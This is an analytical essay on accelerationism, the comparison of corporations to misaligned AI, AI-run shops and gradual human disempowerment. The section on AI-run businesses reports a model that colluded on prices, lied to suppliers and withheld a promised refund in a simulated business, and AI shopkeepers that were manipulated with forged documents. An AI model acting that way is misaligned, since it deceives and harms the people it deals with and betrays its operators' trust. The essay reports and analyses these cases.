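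This reply succeeds only because of how Land defines capital. By that definition, Soviet planners were serving capital when they rapidly built steelworks in the 1930s, even though the steelworks had no shareholders. The definition doesn't distinguish a factory whose owners keep the gains from one whose workers do, which is the distinction Srnicek and Williams cared about.

Land's reply is stronger as a claim about competition. Suppose two countries could each raise output by 4% a year, but one takes half of the gain as shorter hours and grows by 2%. After 35 years its output has doubled, while the other's has nearly quadrupled. If the richer country can then buy up or conquer the poorer one, the shorter hours won't last. But countries that choose shorter hours don't always lose out this badly. German workers worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work fewer than 1,400 now, and Germany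 remains a leading exporter.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes its name from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supported much of the work on AI risk. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter to a mix of support and bafflement. He later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.

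That July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive the movement's aims from physics. They start from Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb more energy from its surroundings, and infer that the universe favours whatever captures usable energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, and intelligence helps them do it better. Jezos and bayeslord regard companies and states as larger organisms made of many people. Because markets give resources to the most useful ones, they consider capitalism a form of intelligence too, an idea they credit to Land. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping to bring about a "technocapital singularity".

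In the physics, the favoured futures turn energy into entropy, but in the movement's stated aim they turn it into "utility". A forest fire turns stored energy into entropy much faster than living trees do, but that doesn't make the fire desirable. Utility has to be useful to someone, and physics doesn't determine who benefits.

One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* made the same objection directly, saying that what the universe does isn't automatically good. He reported that e/acc supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless. That answer is about what is likely to happen, so it doesn't address whether the outcome is good.

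The notes also use a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue against regulation. Fisher showed that natural selection raises average fitness faster when individuals differ more in fitness. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year while the other doesn't grow. Their combined size grows by 10% in the first year and by about 10.9% in the second, because the faster firm is then the larger one. If each firm grew by 10% a year instead, their combined growth would stay at 10%.

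Variety therefore has some value, and a regulator who makes every firm alike loses it. But the calculation only shows which firms will make up more of the economy. It would come out the same if the faster-growing firm sold cigarettes, so it doesn't show whether anyone is better off.

### Where e/acc accepts replacement and where it denies it

The notes accept that machines may succeed humans. They express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars. Land similarly compares living things to the clay that DNA left behind. But Jezos wants consciousness to survive, while Land cares only that intelligence does.

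Other supporters emphasize the benefits to people. In a tweet, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, described himself as a moderate Democrat and wrote that the movement wants "as much human abundance as possible." Xenogothic, who belongs to the older accelerationist scene, quotes the tweet with amusement in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) and takes it as an admission that e/acc is accelerationism for centrists.

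According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Jezos has denied that he accepts machines killing everyone, on the grounds that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This reasoning doesn't rule out replacing people with conscious machines, since a world of such machines could contain more consciousness than ours. According to the notes, conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, but this is stated without evidence, and chess programs already beat every human player without any sign of being conscious.

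The same commenter thinks the real division is over whether to trust markets to keep AI on the side of people. Some sympathisers don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading?* takes the risk of extinction seriously because of its author's affinity with e/acc. It quotes Sam Altman's 2017 guess that humans would either merge successfully with machines or become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

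### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows more of Land's vocabulary than the e/acc notes do and reverses more of his meaning. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine". He describes an upward spiral in which falling prices free up money, which creates demand that entrepreneurs meet with new products. He lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

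But Andreessen also writes that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology, whereas Land sees them as only its temporary host. Andreessen expects the spiral to support 50 billion people or more. In his Aeon essay *The No-Human Future*, Vincent Le writes that technologists who expect something close to paradise and white nationalists who want to burn the world down have both misunderstood accelerationism, and he is right at least about Andreessen's use of Land.

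Andreessen argues that people will gain, partly by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. Most of that value reaches people as cheaper or better products, which benefit them only if they have money to spend.

Andreessen expects people to have incomes because he says comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's point that even the best producer of everything gains by buying some things from others. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or check 100 invoices in an hour, while a person can write one report or check ten invoices. It makes sense for the person to check invoices and the machine to write reports. But if the machine costs $1 an hour, it can check ten invoices for ten cents, so no employer will pay the person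 more than ten cents an hour. Comparative advantage means the person still has useful work to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

Andreessen points out that technology has raised wages for 300 years. Throughout that time, machines still needed people to work alongside them, and Land expects that need to end. Andreessen also asserts that people will stay in charge but doesn't answer Land's reasons for doubting it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls Land the sharpest accelerationist thinker and urges readers to face his arguments without giving up human agency.

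Investors are the most certain winners. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling charity a waste and recommending "inspiring startups" instead, and notes that Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of AI companies. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. This self-interest is a reason to check the argument that everyone gains when investors do, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

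### Land and neoreaction

Land moved to Shanghai and, according to Spike Art Magazine, resurfaced in the 2010s among neoreactionary bloggers. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, as the closest thing neoreaction has to a founder, and Land as its other main figure. Yarvin thinks journalists, academics and officials really govern democracies. He would replace this system with a chief executive who answers to shareholders. Land wrote admiringly of Yarvin in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), which gave the movement its other name.

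The shareholders of such a state gain. Residents would have no vote, and their protection would be the freedom to move to a competing state. This works well for people whom states want to attract. A young engineer who pays $30,000 a year in fees and costs the state $10,000 in services could choose among many states. A retired cleaner who pays $5,000 and costs $20,000 could also leave, but no state run for profit would want to take her in.

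Land's writing on race has drawn even stronger objections. He has predicted a "hyper-racism", which VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* summarises as intelligent elites pulling ahead while "genetic refuse" stays behind. According to *Nick Land*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, cut ties with him in March 2017 over tweets about Muslims and immigrants, although a note in the article asks for a better source. In Sobchak's October 2025 interview for The Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Land calls himself a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist" and says that he likes liberalism and fears that mass immigration will destroy the trust it depends on.

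Even if intelligence differs between people, that doesn't make anyone human refuse. Land's theory of capital doesn't support his racial views either, because differences between humans will hardly matter if machines are about to overtake everybody. In "Meltdown" he accused the left of defending community and nation against everything foreign, but he now wants to protect the culture of liberal England from immigration. Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), refuses to be polite to a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". That charge fits the way Land treats every human still at work as proof that the process is unfinished.

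### Readers and influence

Land became much better known in 2025. The New World reports his conversation with the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin, and an episode of Tucker Carlson's show in which the occult researcher Conrad Flynn called him "huge in Silicon Valley". Flynn told Carlson that Land thinks AI developers are building the demons of the Book of Revelation. Land told Sobchak that by possession he meant thoughts that come from outside the self. But he told her that the CCRU's "Lemurs", beings that supposedly haunt human minds, were not metaphors and were roughly "time-traveling AIs from the future". So he means at least some of his talk of invasion from the future literally.

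He promised Sobchak's readers no benefit. He said that "the acceleration isn't progress" and that the only choice left to people was to cooperate with the process instead of resisting it.

In February 2026 Palladium's founder, Wolf Tivy, gave a party for Land in a San Francisco mansion. VICE's reporter heard that the mansion belonged to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Altman. Yarvin met Land for the first time and did most of the talking. Land told the audience that Yarvin's model of government was still "completely unsurpassed" and that he would like to see the world break up into microstates, though he didn't expect it soon.

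Le's *Unknown Lands* also appeared in 2026. The Paris End (2026) describes it as the first book-length appraisal of Land. Le wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, before the press took an interest.

All this is good evidence that people in the technology industry know about Land and that some read him. In October 2025, partners at a16z discussed him on the firm's show. Evidence that he changed what companies do would be a decision, such as an investment or a product launch, that someone made differently because of him. VICE asserts that his ideas have begun to influence "the policies of the most powerful people on Earth" but doesn't name a policy. Chicago Booth's podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* supports a similar claim by quoting Andreessen's manifesto, but the quotation shows only that Andreessen cited Land.

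Resemblance is even weaker evidence of Land's influence. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) finds a lot in common between Musk's ideas and Land's, but Musk could have found such ideas elsewhere. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* notes that what Land said about technology on television in the 1990s was close in substance to what Wired was printing. An earlier profile, Prospect's *Nick Land the alt-writer*, judged that he lacked the access to powerful people that reports attributed to Yarvin.

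Andreessen is the strongest candidate for someone Land influenced, because he names Land in his manifesto and controls a great deal of money. But he co-founded his firm in 2009, and in 2011 he published "Why Software Is Eating the World", which predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. He was already investing on that basis 12 years before the manifesto.

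## Corporations described as slow artificial intelligences

Andreessen trusts companies to turn new technology into benefits for everyone. Charles Stross thinks companies are themselves a technology, and that people have already lost control of it. In a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, he said artificial intelligence appeared between 1553 and 1844, as the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations".

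The later date is when Britain passed a law letting anyone register a company for a fee. Before that, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A registered company was a legal person that could outlive its founders and pursue a goal for generations, though only as fast as people could hold meetings and sign papers.

### Stross, Chiang and Doctorow

According to Stross, companies make different things but share a hidden goal of bringing in revenue. A company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Staff come and go like the cells in a body, and even a chief executive can be replaced, as Harvey Weinstein's dismissal that autumn had shown. A company usually gets its revenue by selling its product, but it may also try to change its surroundings so that it gets money in other ways.

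Stross's main example is the car industry, along with the oil companies, road builders and insurers around it. Car makers lobbied for laws and town plans that favoured drivers. Stross counts the 1.25 million people who die on the roads each year as a side effect of the industry's push to sell cars. This account is too simple, because many people bought cars for good reasons, and roads are dangerous whoever makes the vehicles. Stross also credits governments with making cars much safer than in the 1930s.

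He regards regulators as the main protection against companies, but says an industry can capture its regulator, because the people who understand the industry mostly come from it. Regulators can also act too late, as with the European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, which arrived in 2011, when advertisers already had other ways to track people. Land expected the same kind of delay and welcomed it.

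Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. In the passages that New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints, Chiang finds it odd that a machine could be cleverer than any human yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. This reminds him of corporations, whose managers are capable of asking that question but aren't rewarded for it under capitalism and learn to defer to the market.

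This version doesn't require a corporation to have a mind. A manager may know that her product harms teenagers and that her bonus depends on selling it. In a passage that the blogger Tim Boucher quotes, Chiang wants the machines to "wake up", meaning that corporations should recognise the consequences of what they do.

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow had made the comparison two years earlier, in *Skynet Ascendant* (2015). He asked why people feared AI so much when it still performed so badly, and suggested that they really feared corporations. He called humans the "inconvenient gut-flora" of the corporation, which depends on them but can replace any one of them.

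Doctorow still holds this view. In April 2026, after a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, he offered people who fear AI a bargain in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. If they first helped him build open, publicly owned software to free people from the big technology companies, he would then help them fight any dangerous AI that was still a threat. The bargain makes sense only if the work against dangerous AI can safely be delayed. Doctorow, who calls current AI a "word-guessing program", thinks it can, though the steep rise in FrontierMath scores is a reason to doubt it.

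### Hillis and Leggett

Danny Hillis, a computer scientist known for his work on parallel computers, is less hostile to corporations. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) wrote that people design companies and governments to serve them, but do so imperfectly, so these organisations develop goals of their own. He added that we couldn't feed ourselves without them.

Hillis (2019), in the talk *Emergences*, went further, claiming that nobody controls a large corporation, not even its founder or shareholders. He relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics which says roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has states. For example, a goalkeeper who can only dive left will miss the shots that go right. A corporation has far more states than one person could match.

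The law proves less than Hillis thinks, because a controller only has to match the differences that affect the intended result. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air, and a judge can close a company without knowing what each department is doing. Hillis's argument is stronger for detailed control. A founder who wants 100,000 employees to treat every customer kindly will probably fail.

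In the discussion that followed, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people had become healthier and better at reaching their own goals during the same period that corporations and modern states developed. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power, which technology may now be shifting towards corporations. Gopnik's evidence shows that people can do well alongside powerful artificial agents, but it doesn't show why they did. One possible reason is the labour tether, since companies needed those people as workers.

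Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021) argues that the dangerous machine is the whole corporate market, not any single firm. Investors with limited liability can lose only what they put in, so most of them care only about their return. Managers who put anything else first risk their jobs. The firms that most ruthlessly ignore other results attract the most capital and grow. Leggett concludes that this market is already a superintelligence, that it values human life only as a means to a return, and that it almost certainly threatens humanity's survival.

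The description of corporations as slow AIs is close to Land's claim that capitalism is an AI, though its verdict differs, and it has the same weakness of treating an economy as an agent. Competition can favour ruthless firms even if the economy has no aim, but it sometimes favours honest ones, as when customers leave a firm that cheats them for a rival that doesn't.

Hillis and Leggett also disagree about whose wishes corporations override. Hillis wrote that no intelligent chief executive believes the company efficiently serves its shareholders, whereas Leggett thinks corporations serve shareholders far too well. Hillis's account fits a chief executive who wastes $100 million on a takeover because she wants to run a bigger company. Leggett's fits a manufacturer that saves $100 million by dumping waste in a river and pays the money out in dividends. Giving shareholders more power might stop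 the takeover but would probably encourage the dumping.

### Forerunners

Leggett traces the idea back to Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "artificial man". Hobbes compared corporations, which exist inside the state, to worms in a man's entrails, whereas Doctorow compares people to gut flora inside the corporation. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, has updated Hobbes's picture. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* reports that he compares the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and corporations to narrow AIs, which serve particular ones.

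Norbert Wiener, whose vocabulary of feedback Plant and Land adopted, came closer to the modern version of the idea. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gave the most careful early statement of this view in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012). He argued that corporations meet a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. They keep their knowledge partly in databases and mostly in the heads of their staff, and they reason through their business procedures. Kuipers cited Apple's removal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as evidence that a large corporation is a separate agent from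 its most powerful member.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, since any club can vote out its chairman. Kuipers anticipated this objection and replied that a corporation makes decisions through office politics, as a brain does through competing signals between neurons. If things went badly, he expected corporations to subjugate people rather than exterminate them, and he compared people in that situation to dairy cows. But he thought laws and social pressure could still make corporations behave responsibly.

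Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* began from the reward-button scenario that Land discussed in "Pythia Unbound". It suggested that profit had long been close to human welfare but not identical to it. The easiest way to make money had been to invent things people wanted, but that was no longer always true once companies were powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves.

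### The argument and the case of leaded petrol

The essays differ in detail but share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A corporation has a goal that the people in it need not share.
2. It pursues this goal through rules and incentives that stay in place when the people change.
3. It resists attempts to correct it.
4. Its goal conflicts seriously with what people need.
5. So misaligned artificial agents, meaning agents whose goals differ from the ones people want them to have, already exist.

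Leaded petrol, which Stross mentions in passing, is a good test because historians have documented it thoroughly. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol worked too, but nobody could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive. That October, five workers who handled it at a Standard Oil plant died of lead poisoning. Ethyl suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed the next year.

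For about four decades, most research on the safety of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. The American government began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person.

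The case supports the premises about rules and resistance well. Nobody who ran Ethyl in 1924 was still in charge in 1970, yet the company kept selling and defending the additive. Presumably few of its clerks and chemists wanted to harm children, so the premise about goals fits too.

The slow-AI account is better at explaining why the harm lasted than why it started, because Midgley knew about the danger and chose to hide it. He had suffered from lead poisoning himself in 1923, and the next year he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to persuade them that it was safe.

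The harm didn't depend on private profit either. Algeria, whose refineries belong to the state, was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. One reader of a reply to Chiang said that the comparison had impressed him until he noticed how much "motivated reasoning" it takes to single out corporations. Hillis and Kuipers avoid this problem by including governments.

### What company law requires

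Retelling Stross's talk in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) writes that corporations pursue a single objective, profit. Stross was more careful, saying that real companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip maximiser, have several aims at once, including their stated business, profit, growth and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Doctorow claimed in 2015 that the law forbids managers from treating people with empathy, because they must side with investors whenever doing so would make the investors richer. In a December 2017 Boing Boing post about Stross's talk, he called the supposed duty to put profit above everything else a "lie". His later view is closer to the law, at least in the United States.

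The case usually cited for a strict duty to shareholders is *Dodge v. Ford*, decided in Michigan in 1919. Henry Ford wanted to hold back dividends to expand production and sell cars more cheaply, and two of his shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The court stated that a company exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million, but it let him go ahead with his new factory. In 2010 a Delaware court similarly ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of another shareholder, eBay.

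Kuipers explains why such rulings don't require companies to maximise profit. American courts normally presume that directors act in the company's best interests. Directors can spend money on workers, customers or the environment if they can justify it by the long-term value to shareholders. As an exception, they must get the highest price once the sale of the company becomes inevitable. In 2014 the US Supreme Court observed that corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

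The pressure towards profit therefore comes less from the law than from competition, investors and the way companies pay their managers. People can change these things, though not easily.

Kuipers also suspects that the real aim behind "shareholder value" is the corporation's own wealth and power, since a corporation is safer when shareholders leave their money in it. But the economist William Lazonick found that the large American companies in the S&P 500 index spent 91% of their earnings between 2003 and 2012 on dividends and share buybacks. An agent with a strong drive to acquire resources would have kept more of that money.

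### Where the likeness fails

A corporation resembles the feared machine in some properties more than in others.

| Property | Large corporation | Superintelligence in the usual scenario | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | several aims, with revenue as a condition of survival | one fixed goal | partial |
| Speed | weeks or years for a major decision | far faster than people | weak |
| Ceiling on intelligence | combines many people's knowledge, but people must have the ideas | far above any human | weak |
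| Unity | owners, managers and departments often disagree | acts as one agent | weak |
| Dependence on human parts | needs staff at nearly every step | could manage without people | weak |
| Means of shutdown | bankruptcy, court orders, strikes | might prevent any attempt | weak |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the analogy between corporations and AI misleading, partly because corporations are made of people and don't act as coherent single agents. An employee who thinks a product is dangerous can leak documents to a newspaper, which is one reason the public knows so much about tobacco companies. The kind of AI people fear has no employees who could do this. But a future AI might turn out to be many separate programs that disagree, which would make it more like a corporation.

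The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how completely people can shut down a corporation. It had about 85,000 employees when an American jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It could not copy itself to another country and carry on, and almost nothing remained of it when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

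But closing a company doesn't necessarily end what it was doing. Most of Andersen's accountants went to work for its competitors. Stross cites the American telephone monopoly, which the government broke up into seven regional companies that later merged into a few large ones. Campaigners can also correct a company without closing it. Doctorow himself, on Pluralistic, describes Indigenous groups whose legal challenges made corporations drop plans that would have damaged the groups' land.

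### Whether a firm can out-think its members

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied to the comparison in "Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?" (2018). He accepted that a corporation can do far more than one person because it can work on many things at once. But somebody in the corporation has to think of each idea, so its ideas can't be much better than those of its cleverest members, and they don't come any faster. A superintelligence would have no such limit. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in "Things That Are Not Superintelligences", a 2015 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

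Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and everyone recognises the right answer when they see it. The chance that at least one employee solves it is 63% with 100 employees and more than 99% with 500. But if the problem is beyond every employee, the chance is zero even with a million.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. With the help of some strong young players and long discussions, the crowd played much better than its average member could have, but Kasparov still won.

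Chess is a hard test for a group because one person can hold the whole problem in mind. Nobody knows enough to build an airliner alone, but Boeing and Airbus build them every week by dividing the work. A company can therefore outperform its best members on tasks that can be divided, but Miles and Alexander are right about tasks that need a single insight.

Defenders of the slow-AI essays reply that the comparison was never about cleverness. One reader of Alexander's blog wrote that corporations are a better guide than human psychology to what an AI might want, because neither corporations nor computers have evolved human emotions. This answer is good but limited. The history of corporations does show how easily people create something that pursues a slightly wrong goal and then struggle to correct it.

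But the harm a wrong goal can do depends on how clever its owner is. Scientists such as Clair Patterson, who measured how much lead people had absorbed, eventually beat Ethyl because they understood lead at least as well as Ethyl's experts did. They might have lost to an opponent that understood everything better than they did. So the fact that people have survived several centuries of corporations is weak evidence that they would survive a superintelligence with equally bad goals.

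### Fear of AI as projection

Some of the essays also claim that executives fear AI because they see their own companies in it. Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Stross called Musk's alarm about AI "mirror blind", and Doctorow endorsed the idea in his Boing Boing post.

Alexander disputed this claim in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs are alike in an important way, in that both can know what people value without having any reason to care. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company doesn't earn money from those friendships. But he denied that this likeness makes fear of AI absurd. He wrote that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes from this that engineers will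 never build such a plant.

He also pointed out that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the theory behind the fear, and that scientists such as Stephen Hawking supported it before the technology billionaires did. Film stars campaign against global warming, but Hollywood's bad treatment of many people has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. They were right about most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that fears of AI don't reflect a real threat, only the inability of technologists to see moderation as a virtue, and Alexander was right to object to that.

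Projection could still explain why some executives find the paperclip maximiser so easy to believe in, but that wouldn't show they are wrong. The rest of the slow-AI argument suggests they may be right. If people have repeatedly built organisations whose goals went wrong, the likely builders of powerful AI, which are themselves such organisations, could easily repeat the mistake.

Chiang also had a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anybody's psychology. He thought the idea of superintelligence was so vague that a superintelligence could equally well be a kindly genie or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. He doesn't address the objection from readers of Alexander's reply that even the mathematician might seize materials from us to build more computers, as Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals implies.

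### Businesses run by AI

The comparison between corporations and AI changes when AI systems start to do a corporation's work. Hillis noticed an early stage of this in 2019. A clerk could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense in a particular case. Now the policy is often built into the software, and the clerk can't help even if she wants to.

Since 2025, companies have gone further and let AI systems run small businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the products, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft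 drinks that cost about $15. It also told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive. In December 2025 it reported that the business had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. The chief executive helped less than Anthropic had hoped, because it approved most of the favours customers asked for. Simple procedures helped more, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI shop therefore improved when it became more bureaucratic, which fits Kuipers's description of business procedures as the way a corporation reasons.

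Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. When Andon Labs added an AI chief executive to restore order, one reporter produced a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation meant to bring joy to the staff, along with minutes of an imaginary board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers. Both AIs accepted the documents, prices fell to zero again, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

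These shopkeepers did not behave like paperclip maximisers, since they gave up their goal whenever somebody asked them to. In February 2026, however, Andon Labs reported different behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. It turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, but it also agreed on prices with competitors, lied to suppliers, and deliberately withheld a refund it had promised a customer. The customers were simulated, and the model showed signs of detecting this, so it might behave better in a real shop. Even so, it set aside ethical limits because of the goal people had given it, much as Chiang says managers do.

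Replacing staff with AI could also remove the safeguard of employees judging orders independently. Suppose a harmful order has to pass through five employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If four of the five are replaced by copies of one AI model that always decide alike, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance falls to 19%. If the model refused half the time, the chance would be 55%, higher than with five people. A company that uses AI could therefore be safer or more dangerous than one that employs people, depending on how developers train the model.

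Lawyers have begun to consider how owners might control an AI manager. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, proposes that owners write duties of loyalty and care into a contract with it, monitor it closely, and keep the power to remove it. He thinks owners will monitor it more carefully if they are liable for harm it does to others. An AI manager would also need a reliable way to identify its owners, which the one at The Wall Street Journal lacked.

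## How dependence on human labour keeps institutions serving people

The shops that AI systems ran in 2025 still needed people to stock the shelves and buy the drinks. "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) considers what would happen if AI could supply nearly everything that companies, governments and cultures now get from people. It argues that these institutions would slowly stop serving people, even if every AI followed its instructions. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

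In paraphrase, they make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them this way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces the work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
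4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If these failures build up together, people will permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and they may not survive.

Most of the argument depends on the difference between explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is what people do deliberately to change an institution's behaviour, such as voting, choosing one shop over another, or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the extent to which an institution does what people want because it needs them. The owner of a remote mine may build a clinic because sick miners can't dig coal, even if no miner voted for it and the owner doesn't care about anyone's health. Kulveit and colleagues think people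 underrate implicit alignment because they have never lived without it.

Explicit control often depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need human labour. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to spend elsewhere, which most people earn by working. Even an election relies partly on labour, because a president who loses and refuses to leave needs officials and soldiers to keep obeying him.

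*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, takes a more relaxed view. It accepts that A-corps, the legal entities it proposes for AI agents, could accumulate resources, but argues that people will still be able to protect their political power by voting, electing representatives and regulating AI. This describes people's legal rights fairly, but a government might stop honouring the votes of people it had no other reason to listen to. Pensioners vote, rarely work and do well in most rich democracies, but this doesn't show that votes alone are enough, because no democracy has ever had an almost entirely retired population. Those governments still depend on younger workers, who expect to be pensioners one day.

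AI could also make existing faults worse without weakening anyone's vote. Suppose an insurer makes money by rejecting valid claims from customers who won't appeal. Its clerks can guess who those customers are, but they make mistakes and sometimes relent and pay. Software that predicted who wouldn't appeal would find more of these customers, and it would be working as the insurer intended.

### The economy

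Most people live on their own or a relative's wages. Firms pay these wages because they need the work, and people spend them on food, housing and holidays, so firms earn money by producing what people want. This doesn't require anyone to be kind. A shoe factory needs machinists, and the machinists buy bread, which gives a baker a reason to bake it.

AI could replace machinists and bakers, and later the managers who decide what to make. Their wages would stop, and so would most of their spending. Firms would then produce for whoever still had money, mainly other firms and the owners of the machines. Strikes would have no effect, because there would be no work to withhold.

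This can happen without any employer wanting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar "erosion of control", in which companies replace human managers because keeping them would leave the company at an immediate disadvantage. If one supplier's software answers an order in a second and another supplier's sales manager answers the next morning, customers will move to the faster supplier until the slower one buys the software too.

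Dependence on human labour could become a weaker check on institutions long before people lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams' work departs from human values but still beats the work of people without assistants, the economy will reward it. An editor who approves 50 machine-written articles a day and reads five of them still has a job, but her judgement affects little of what the newspaper prints.

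One objection is that people will own the AI and so receive its profits. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised this in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He also pointed to kings, who went from having absolute power to being figureheads. He fears that if people owned a vast machine economy but neither produced anything nor understood it, their property rights might not be respected.

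The example shows that owning the old source of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. But the owners of AI would own the new source, and many aristocrats did well anyway. The Duke of Westminster is still one of the richest people in Britain. Duvenaud conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. A bigger weakness of the reply about ownership is that most people own very little, so they would miss out on the profits even if property rights held.

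### The state

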